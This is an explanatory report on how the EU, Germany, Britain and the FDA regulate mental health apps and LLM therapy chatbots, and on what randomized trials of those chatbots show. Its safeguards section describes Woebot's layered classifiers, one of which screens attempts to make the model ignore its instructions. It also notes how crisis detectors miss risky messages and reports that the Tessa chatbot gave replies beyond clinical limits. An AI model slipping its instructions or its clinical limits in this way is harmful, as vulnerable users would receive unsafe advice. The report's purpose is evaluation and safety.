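In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a mental health app as a treatment decides for itself whether the app is a medical device and which risk class it belongs to. It can certify most devices in the lowest class on its own. For higher classes, it has to hire a notified body, a private organization that an EU country has designated to check devices. The company then puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state, without prior review by a central agency like the FDA.

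Until 2021, most medical apps in the European Union were in the lowest class. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, moved nearly all of them into higher classes, at least in principle.

### When software counts as a device

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The "intended purpose" is the use the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in its advertising and in its clinical evaluation. Under recital 19, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, software for general purposes is not a device even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

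The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member state representatives, explains how to apply these definitions. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) stresses that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a device. The FDA's wellness policy, by contrast, has low risk as a second condition. In Europe, an app that a company presents as a well-being product stays outside device law however ill its users are, though general consumer and product safety law still applies.

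The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) revised its software guidance on June 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) found useful clarifications, including a mention of AI, but no substantive changes. The guidance is not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

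According to MDCG, besides having a medical purpose, the software must do more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. Generic treatment pathways not directed at individuals do not count. A May 2025 working draft of MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) gives several mental health examples, including a depression program that picks exercises and videos according to the patient's answers and a schizophrenia program that responds to daily surveys.

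The untested worry app does neither, since it stores what users write and shows everyone the same eight weeks of text. Its maker could therefore argue that it is a digital workbook and not a device, even if it is listed as a treatment for generalized anxiety disorder. The argument is not very strong, because the legal definition depends on purpose and non-binding guidance cannot narrow it. It would be much harder to make if the maker replaced the text with an LLM, which composes each reply from what the individual user has typed.

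### Class I under the old directive

Before the MDR, companies followed a 1993 directive written mainly for physical products. Its classification rules for powered devices covered matters such as whether a device delivered energy to the body. A therapy app did none of these things, so it usually fell into class I by default.

The maker of a class I app still had to compile a technical file, include an evaluation of the clinical evidence, sign a declaration that the app met the law's requirements and register with a national authority. But nobody outside the company had to read the file before the app went on sale, and the evidence could consist of published research on CBT, with no study of the app itself.

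### Rule 11, clause by clause

The MDR took effect on May 26, 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Its Rule 11 deals specifically with software and has three parts:

- **Information for decisions:** Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
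- **Monitoring:** Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- **Everything else:** All other software is in class I.

MDCG reads the first part broadly. It says that all medical device software characteristically provides information on which somebody bases a decision, which leaves very little for class I. Its two class I examples are an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking. The first part could be read more narrowly, leaving room in class I for self-help treatments, because a course of breathing exercises arguably provides treatment and not information for a decision.

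To help companies choose among the higher classes, MDCG adapted a grid from an international forum of device regulators:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

MDCG treats depression as a serious condition, so software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms belongs in class IIb. Cognitive therapy software is in class IIa if a specialist uses its results to choose the therapy. If the software adapts the treatment of depression based on its own diagnostic feedback, MDCG puts it in class III under a different provision, Rule 22. That rule covers treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the patient is managed, with automated defibrillators as the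 standard example.

This could matter a great deal for LLM therapy tools. A chatbot that infers from a conversation that someone's depression has worsened, and changes its exercises accordingly, would closely resemble the class III example. Its maker would argue that the model only responds to what people tell it and diagnoses nobody, and could point out that MDCG's depression program also chooses exercises from patients' answers. None of the examples settles when responding to a patient counts as diagnosis.

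### The worry app under both regimes

The worry app's maker would face quite different checks depending on its claim, the date and the technology.

| Version of the app | Likely status | Outside review before sale | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calmer days in eight weeks", before or after 2021 | Not a device | None | None |
| "Treats generalized anxiety disorder", old directive | Class I | None | An evaluation that the maker writes and keeps on file |
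| "Treats generalized anxiety disorder", MDR | Class IIa or IIb | Notified body audits the company and examines technical files | An evaluation that is open to the notified body's scrutiny |
| Same claim, with an LLM that assesses users and adapts their treatment | Class IIa, IIb or III | Notified body, with the closest review in class III | In class III, normally a clinical investigation |

The choice between IIa and IIb in the third row depends on whether generalized anxiety disorder counts as serious. It probably does, by analogy with depression, and MDCG's grid puts apps that treat serious conditions in class IIb. A maker might still argue for IIa by saying that its users have milder symptoms.

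A device in a higher class does not automatically need a clinical trial. COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, explains in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that only class III and implantable class IIb devices need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. The worry app's maker could try to rely on published trials of a similar app, such as Daylight, but it would have to show that the two products are equivalent and that it has sufficient access to the other product's data. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes these thresholds as high, and a competitor has little reason to share its data. The forty-customer pilot would be a poor substitute for those trials. In practice the maker would probably need its own study, but the MDR does not require a control group or set a minimum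 benefit.

Under the old directive, the maker could have finished the paperwork in weeks if its file was in order. Under the MDR, it has to build a quality management system that passes an audit and pay fees that commonly run to tens of thousands of euros, and it often waits more than a year. It must then produce periodic safety reports, every year for class IIb and at least every two years for class IIa.

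The MDR made it much more expensive to claim that an app treats a disorder but left the well-being exclusion in place, so small companies have more reason to claim only that their apps help users feel calmer. The stricter rules may well have improved the apps that are still regulated as medical devices while pushing others out of that regulation.

### Old declarations that remain valid until 2028

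Many existing apps have not had to meet the new standard yet. Some class I devices needed a notified body for the first time under the MDR. Legislators originally let companies keep selling these devices until May 2024 if they had signed their declarations before the MDR applied. There were too few notified bodies to handle the work in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to December 31, 2028. To qualify, companies had to apply to a notified body by May 26, 2024, and sign an agreement with one by that September.

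An app that its maker declared a class I treatment in 2020 can therefore still be sold legally in December 2026, even if no outside body has finished reviewing its evidence. A company launching an identical app today needs a certificate first.

The extension applies only if the maker does not significantly change the device's design or intended purpose. If the worry app had qualified for the extension, replacing its fixed text with an LLM would almost certainly end it. The maker would then need a certificate before releasing the new version.

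Other apps may be in class I because their makers misread Rule 11 or chose a convenient reading. Fimea, the Finnish regulator, notes that the manufacturer is responsible for the assessment. A company can choose class I without anyone's agreement, and a mistake may be discovered only if an authority investigates. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the Commission's evaluation of the MDR found divergent classifications, particularly for software and borderline products. The consultancy OpenRegulatory called the class I situation a "mess" that had lasted since 2020.

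None of this shows how many mental health apps are in the wrong class. Until registration in the EU's central device database became compulsory in 2026, anyone counting them would have had to search scattered national records. Apps sold as wellness products would not appear in the database.

### Germany's prescription apps

Germany added its own check by deciding which apps its public health insurers must pay for. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe an app that the country's device regulator, BfArM, has listed as a *digitale Gesundheitsanwendung* (digital health application), or DiGA. The first apps joined the list in October 2020, including velibra, a program for anxiety disorders.

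An app needs a CE mark before its maker can apply. BfArM then has three months to examine the app's data protection and security and assess whether it has a "positive healthcare effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their care. The maker must demonstrate the effect in a comparative study. Many of the early DiGAs were class I devices under the old directive, so BfArM may have been the first outside party their makers had to convince with evidence.

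A maker without a finished study can apply for a provisional listing. It submits preliminary data and a plan for a study by an independent institute, and normally gets a year to complete the study, with a possible extension. Insurers pay for prescriptions of the app during this period. If the study fails, BfArM removes the app.

Most makers have used this route. According to the public insurers' national association, BfArM had admitted 68 apps by the end of 2024, only 12 of which had shown a benefit from the start. Fewer than a dozen had left the list, and most of the rest had become permanent. Mental disorders were the largest category.

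Makers set their own price for the first year, and insurers then negotiate a new one. First-year prices averaged more than €500, and negotiated prices were less than half that. The price of the insomnia program somnio, for example, fell from €464 to about €225. These cuts have hurt some companies despite guaranteed coverage. The obesity app zanadio had such coverage, which Pear never had in the United States, but its maker, aidhere, filed for insolvency in 2023 after an arbitration board reduced the app's price.

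The insurers object to paying full price for apps whose benefits are not yet proven. Their complaint is reasonable, since 56 of 68 apps started that way. The scheme's defenders can answer that the provisional year pays for studies that small companies could not otherwise afford, and that it ends with a decision. No American wellness app faces such a deadline. Both sides might agree that the choice of control is a weakness. BfArM can accept a comparison with no treatment, which tends to make an app look more effective, if that reflects the care patients actually receive.

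Germany opened the scheme to class IIb devices in 2024, but their manufacturers must prove a medical benefit before listing and cannot use the provisional route. The worry app's maker would therefore have a strong financial reason to argue for class IIa.

### Britain's separate rules

Great Britain left the EU before the MDR applied and kept regulations based on the old directives. An app that needs a notified body in France may therefore still be a class I device in England, where its maker can certify it without outside review. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

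In February 2025 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance on digital mental health technology. The charity Wellcome had funded its work on the subject with NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use. Under the guidance, a product is likely to be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or monitor a mental health condition and its software does more than present simple information. An LLM therapy tool intended to treat depression would meet both conditions. A fixed course of reading might not, even if it covers the same material.

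This guidance is clearer than anything the FDA or MDCG has written for makers of mental health apps, but it explains existing law and does not move any product into a higher risk class. Later in 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare, including systems that change after they go on sale. The commission covers medical AI in general and does not focus on therapy chatbots.

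### The proposed revision of the MDR

Companies have complained about Rule 11 since before it took effect. Osborne Clarke observes that the rule's broad wording often pushed software into class IIa or IIb and required full involvement by a notified body. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission responded with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the MDR and its sister regulation on laboratory tests. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, a Commission representative said the aim for software was to match the class more closely to clinical risk.

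The proposed Rule 11 would put medical software in class I by default, with exceptions. Software for a critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible harm, would be in class III. Software for a serious situation, with a risk of serious deterioration, would be in class IIb. Class IIa would cover software for a non-serious situation, software that drives clinical management in a serious situation, and software that informs clinical management in a serious or critical situation.

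That last exception seems to cancel the starting point. If a disease that is neither critical nor serious puts software in class IIa, it is hard to think of any medical software that would remain in class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) says the change would lower the class of some software and free it from outside review. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* warns that the wording could worsen the shortage of class I software, and COCIR concludes that class I "appears not possible". On the text as proposed, Gleiss Lutz and COCIR have the better reading, and the worry app with a treatment claim would still be in class IIa or above.

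COCIR proposes classifying software partly by whether a health professional oversees its use. Software for a non-serious condition would be in class I with or without oversight. Software for a serious condition would be in class IIa with oversight and IIb without. This is appealing for hospital software, where a doctor can catch an error, but it would classify self-help apps erratically. The worry app has no clinician, so it would be in class IIb if its maker described the users' anxiety as serious and in class I, with no outside review, if the maker called it mild. COCIR criticizes the Commission's distinction between "informing" and "driving" treatment because manufacturers could choose whichever word suited them. Its own proposal has much the same weakness for conditions whose severity varies from person to person.

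Other parts of the proposal would reduce monitoring after sale. According to Gleiss Lutz, makers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of annually, and makers of class IIa devices only when necessary. Certificates, which now expire after at most five years, could last indefinitely with periodic reviews. Small companies would get at least 25% off notified bodies' fees, and the very smallest at least 50%. The discounts might persuade a few developers to seek certification. The lighter reporting is poorly suited to LLM tools, because a new model can change their behaviour well within two years.

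The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that earn money from independent checks, objected the same day that exemptions from the EU's AI law and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. The current Rule 11 stays in force until Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a final text.

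### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, an AI system that is itself a medical device counts as "high-risk" if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. An LLM therapy tool in class IIa or above would therefore be high-risk, but one in class I, or one sold for well-being, would not be on this ground. Any reform that moved therapy software down to class I would remove both the notified body's assessment and the high-risk status that depends on it.

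Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. For a therapy chatbot, these duties would cover problems that a depression trial might miss, such as unreliable answers when users write in slang or a second language.

The duties for medical devices were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. The following month, in its MDR proposal, it suggested exempting medical devices from most of the high-risk requirements. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments rejected that exemption on May 7, 2026, when they agreed on a package of changes to the AI Act. According to Gleiss Lutz, the compromise would let the Commission limit the Act's application where device law already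 gives equivalent protection, though formal adoption was still pending. TÜV-Verband's complaint in December suggests that the argument over exemptions has continued in the MDR reform.

Some of the AI Act's provisions apply whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion chatbot that pressed a suicidal teenager to keep talking instead of calling for help might break either rule. But a regulator would have to establish the manipulation and the likely harm, and bad advice alone is not manipulation. Legislators also stated in a recital that the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment.

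The disclosure rule is simpler. From August 2, 2026, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. A character that claims to be a human therapist would plainly be a problem. But disclosure does not tell users whether anyone has tested the chatbot, and people who use ChatGPT for emotional support already know that it is not a person.

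Companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Many of these companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This could lead a company to study how its model affects distressed users on a large scale, but it would be looking for serious dangers and would not have to compare users' anxiety or depression with that of people who got other help.

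## What trials of LLM therapy tools have shown

By November 2026, researchers had published at least 20 randomized trials of mental health tools that use generative AI. On average, the tools helped slightly with depression, but it was unclear whether they helped with anxiety. The benefits were much larger in a few trials, but the best known of these compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list.

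### Replies that nobody can approve in advance

An LLM therapy tool composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can review its replies beforehand the way a clinician can review a scripted chatbot's. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that when someone writes to Therabot, the software sends the model a set of instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message.

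In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared a generative version of Woebot with a scripted one. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted version.

An earlier review may no longer apply once a tool has changed. Tessa was a scripted chatbot that NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, offered to the public. Wallace writes in *The Missing Safety Layer for Mental Health AI* that clinicians had reviewed Tessa, but a technology partner later added generative AI without NEDA's knowledge, and the replies went outside clinical limits.

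### Safeguards and how they fail

Developers therefore surround the model with checks. The generative Woebot had five:

1. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, looked for intent to harm oneself or others. If it found any, the message never reached the LLM and the app offered helplines.
2. A second classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to make the model ignore its instructions.
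3. Rules sent with every message told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
4. Microsoft's content filter screened both the message and the reply for harmful material.
5. The software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words.

The company tested these safeguards with 42 invented users before the trial. Afterwards its staff read all 2,207 replies the model had generated and found none that broke the rules. In one case, a user had written only that they were feeling "hungover", and the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply broke no rule because it contained no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive word, but it was a poor thing to tell someone who may have a drinking problem.

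The clean record also covers only about 27 generated replies per person. The average user had 267 exchanges with the app, so most of what people read was apparently still scripted.

Crisis classifiers can fail because they are trained to detect the wrong signs. Woebot's developers trained theirs to recognize clear intent or recent action. The chatbots in Martinengo and colleagues' audit did not follow up on the message "I am very sad and hopeless", which expresses neither.

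They can also simply make mistakes. Limbic, a British company, puts its own checks around LLMs made by other companies. Its risk detector scored 0.69 on a measure called F1, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). F1 combines recall (the share of risky messages that the detector flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

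If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.69 means that the detector misses 31 of every 100 risky messages. A company could set the detector to catch 95 of them, but at the same F1, nearly half of its alarms would be false. Limbic's classifier for sensitive topics, such as trauma that the chatbot should not probe, scored 0.63, and its check for harmful replies scored 0.73. Using several imperfect checks can be much safer than using one, provided they don't all miss the same messages.

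Human review catches things that software misses, but usually too late. In Dartmouth's trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, staff read its replies after users had received them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. About 100 people used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. Corrections were therefore rare per message, at roughly one in 2,000, but there was about one for every eight users.

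Having staff read every message is practical only in a small trial. Therabot's users wrote about 260 messages each, and at that rate Woebot's 1.5 million users would have produced 390 million messages to check. Limbic used another LLM to score the quality of its larger collection of conversations, after comparing that LLM's scores with clinicians' ratings.

### Trials against a waiting list or nothing

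Some products have been tested only in an uncontrolled pilot. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, where two of the four authors worked. Because the study had no control group, it can show that people were willing to use the chatbot, but not that the chatbot improved their mental health.

The Therabot trial, which Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, was a big improvement on this. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, then gave 106 Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among people with depression, on a scale from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 without it. Dividing the difference by the spread of individual changes, about 6.1 points, gives an effect of roughly 0.58, though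 a different divisor would give a different figure. The published effect was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. Only seven people dropped out, which is unusually few for this field.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average. That figure includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. By week eight, people on the waiting list had improved by 4.22 points, more than half the 7.93-point improvement in the Therabot group.

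Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and about 27% of them were also getting other treatment. Dartmouth College paid for the trial, and the people who ran it had built the chatbot. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, says future studies should include an active control.

### Trials against something else people could use

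In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a purpose-built LLM therapy app, to ChatGPT, or to no intervention for three weeks. Compared with no intervention, ChatMind reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

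The trial found no advantage for ChatMind, but it was too small to rule out a modest one, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. It recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company, which makes the finding a little more believable. The researchers received no reports of adverse events, though three weeks is a short time to look for them.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic's app or PDF workbooks. The company's summary of the trial, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (2024), reports that people used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long. People evidently preferred the app, but despite the extra use, it was only "as safe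 and effective" as the workbooks after six weeks.

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from a trial by Schoshani and colleagues, who randomized 995 distressed university students to a conversational AI agent, face-to-face therapy or a control group. After 12 weeks, ReachMD reports, the AI group scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than the face-to-face therapy group (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67). This surprising result needs replication before anyone concludes that AI works better than therapists. Students rated their own anxiety and knew which group they were in. The chatbot was also available at any hour, so the two groups may have had very different amounts of help. The investigators thought the AI was probably best "as an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

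*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a year-long trial in which researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities either a generative AI chatbot or monthly children's books. The result was clearly null, with anxiety scores differing by 0.10 points between the groups and depression scores by 0.23. The confidence intervals are compatible with a benefit of at most about one point.

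However, this trial probably tested a health information chatbot rather than therapy. The details match the registry entry in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, which describes a tool for answering questions about maternal and infant health and a trial that accepted healthy volunteers. People with few symptoms have little room to improve. The result is good evidence against expecting a general health chatbot to prevent distress, but weak evidence about a tool like Therabot.

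### Whether a skilled conversation is enough

Limbic's best-known study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), measured skill in delivering CBT. It randomized 227 volunteers to one session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary LLM, or the same LLM inside Limbic's system. Then 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale, without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 and the ordinary LLMs 3.2. The company reports that 74.3% of its AI sessions scored above the 90th percentile of human sessions.

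Blinded ratings are a strength that few trials in this field have. The study also tested Limbic's system with four LLMs and found that it performed about equally well with each. That matters because companies keep replacing their models, and a trial of only one model may provide little evidence about the next.

But the study did not test whether anyone got better. A therapist can conduct an excellent session with someone who remains just as depressed. The volunteers also had everyday concerns such as low mood and worry, with no reported risk of self-harm. Limbic separately reports a recovery rate of 52% among the real-world users with the most exposure to its system, against 33% among those with less. That comparison was not randomized, and people who complete more structured sessions may be more motivated or less ill to begin with.

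The table places each study on the scale of evidence described at the start.

| Tool | Participants and length | Comparison | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshot AI's chatbot | 305 adults, up to four months | None | Uncontrolled pilot |
| Therabot | 210 adults, eight weeks | Waiting list | Randomized, weak control |
| ChatMind | 147 adults, three weeks | ChatGPT; no intervention | Randomized, one active control, small |
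| Limbic Care | 540 adults, six weeks | CBT workbooks | Randomized, active control |
| AI agent for students | 995 students, 12 weeks | Face-to-face therapy; control group | Randomized, active control |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 pregnant women and new parents, 12 months | Children's books | Randomized, active control, but not a therapy tool |
| Generative Woebot | 160 adults, two weeks | Scripted Woebot | Randomized, closely matched control, no symptom results |
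| Limbic's system | 227 volunteers, one session | Therapists; ordinary LLMs | Randomized and blinded, no symptom results |

None of these tools has reached the top level, independent replication.

### Harms too rare for these trials to find

The people most likely to come to harm are largely missing from this research. Woebot's trial excluded anyone with a suicide plan or a recent attempt. Limbic's phone therapist, which the FDA has admitted to a pilot programme, is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders. These exclusions are sensible, but people with the same conditions can use an ordinary chatbot at any time.

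Dependence is hard to study because frequent use and a strong bond with a chatbot can also be signs that it is helping. Therabot's users were active on 24 days on average and reported a bond with it similar to what patients feel with a human therapist. The researchers counted both as good signs, and they may be. To check for dependence, a trial would have to track users' friendships, their willingness to see a clinician, and what happens when access ends. In the maternal health trial, the women who used the chatbot more were also more anxious, but anxious people may have had more questions.

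Rare harms are a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a tool causes a serious harm, such as a psychotic episode, in one user in a thousand. The chance of seeing no case among *n* users is 0.999 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000.

The chance of seeing even one was about 10% in the Therabot trial, which had 106 users, and 29% in the student trial, which had 336 people in its AI group.

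A single crisis during a trial would not prove much, because people with depression sometimes have crises without using a chatbot. If one person in a thousand would have a crisis during the trial without the tool, and the tool doubled that to two, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If crises never happened without the tool and it caused one per thousand people, the trial would need about 8,000 people in each group.

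No company is likely to run a trial of that size, so rare harms will have to be found after a product is on sale. At this rate, a tool with 1.5 million users would harm 1,500 of them. Limbic has already analysed conversations from 8,920 users, among whom we would expect about nine cases, but someone has to look for those cases and follow up with users who stop replying.

### The apps at the same age

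LLM therapy tools have more evidence behind them than apps did at a similar stage. Five years after the app stores opened, Donker and colleagues found only eight papers on mental health apps. A meta-analysis of generative AI tools pooled 20 randomized trials four years after the release of ChatGPT. The growth is recent. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, an earlier review of 55 papers on LLMs in mental health, found only four that measured effects on treatment.

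The first trials of scripted chatbots were also modest. In the first randomized trial of one, college students used Woebot for two weeks, and their depression improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who got only information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. The better LLM trials are larger and longer.

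The number of trials has grown faster than their quality. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, Yesil (2026) reports that only two of the 20 trials in the meta-analysis had a low risk of bias, while 14 had a high risk. Bell and colleagues found the same share at low risk, 10%, among trials of self-guided apps. The 20 trials reported little about safety, and few followed people beyond three months.

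### Better than apps, or not yet tested properly

Therabot's effect on anxiety was 0.84, compared with an average of 0.43 for publicly available apps tested against passive controls such as waiting lists. The comparison is reasonably fair because both figures come from weak controls. The student trial suggests that AI can also do well against a much stronger control. But Therabot's confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.30, so its true effect could be no better than that of the average app.

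The pooled results from the 20 trials are less encouraging. The average effect was 0.21 for depression and 0.14 for anxiety, compared with the 0.28 and 0.26 that Linardon and colleagues found for apps. The effect on anxiety was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect on depression when the researchers used a more cautious method. Some of the trials compared one chatbot with another, which would pull the averages down, so these figures don't show that LLM tools are worse than apps, but they give little support to the claim that LLM tools are already better.

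Yesil goes further and warns health systems against paying premium prices when simpler scripted programs do equally well. The evidence is not strong enough to support that either. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, noted that few studies had compared the two kinds directly, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

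Woebot's trial had the right design to test whether generated replies add any benefit, because both groups got the same CBT program and only one got generated replies. However, the trial didn't report symptoms, and the company has since closed the app. A similar trial that measured depression would need about 800 people, fewer than the student trial enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations.

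## How the FDA is handling LLM therapy tools

By December 2026 the FDA had not authorized any LLM therapy tools, so its approach must be inferred mainly from the questions it has asked. In November 2025 it asked its outside advisers about a series of hypothetical products, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It has also started a pilot in which a few companies may offer unauthorized devices to patients while collecting data on how well the devices work.

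### What the advisers made of an invented therapist

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to imagine an adult with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. In this scenario, a doctor prescribes an LLM program that imitates conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

According to the FDA's summary, the committee thought such a product could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas. But much of its safety advice depended on a clinician. The committee said a doctor should examine the patient first, since drug use or a metabolic illness can cause similar symptoms, and should agree on a plan in case the patient gets worse. It also suggested that the software could have a one-tap button for emergency help.

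FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members wanted companies to exclude as few people as possible from trials and to measure how patients cope with daily life as well as their symptoms. Members also wanted companies to count false negatives, cases in which the software misses a sign of danger. Woebot's trial would not have met the first request because it excluded anyone with a suicide plan.

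The committee wanted makers to keep collecting the same kinds of data after a product goes on sale, and to watch for overuse, declining performance and use beyond the original purpose. It thought the label should state who may prescribe the product, how the company tested it, what to do in a crisis and that the user is talking to an AI. Several members thought the label should also describe the foundation model, the general-purpose LLM that the product runs on.

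This advice may not work for the hypothetical patient, who has turned down every offer of therapy and may not go back to the doctor or read the label. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that such patients were unlikely to heed warnings. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, and that regulators may have to limit what these systems do.

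The FDA then asked how the committee's answers would change if the manufacturer extended the product:

| Extended version | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Sold without prescription to people already diagnosed with depression | Conceivable for mild depression only, with proof that it works as well as supervised use and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself, in people no doctor has diagnosed | Substantially riskier; current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
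| Does the same for several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk of all |
| For people aged 21 and under | A much higher standard of evidence, and strong discomfort with any version that lacks a clinician |

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built Therabot, had urged the FDA that day not to insist on one diagnosis per product, because many patients have several conditions. The committee's alarm at the multi-condition version may not have been a rejection of his argument, because that version also made its own diagnoses and involved no doctor, and either feature could explain the reaction. The FDA did not ask about a prescribed tool for both depression and anxiety, which would have tested his argument better.

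Ami Bhatt, the committee's chair, had opened the meeting by saying that it would focus on devices with a medical purpose, not on broadly available generative AI tools. Speakers from the public brought up the wider market anyway. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI wanted the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can be low risk under the existing policy. Zuckerman objected that wellness and medical products overlap, since a person who opens a wellness app with a mild problem can soon be in crisis.

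### A grid for risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in all of medicine, with 26 questions. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, presented it as part of an effort to bring AI medical products to market faster, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and proposes no change of policy, according to the FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

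The paper suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without pointing to any action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes an action entirely by itself.

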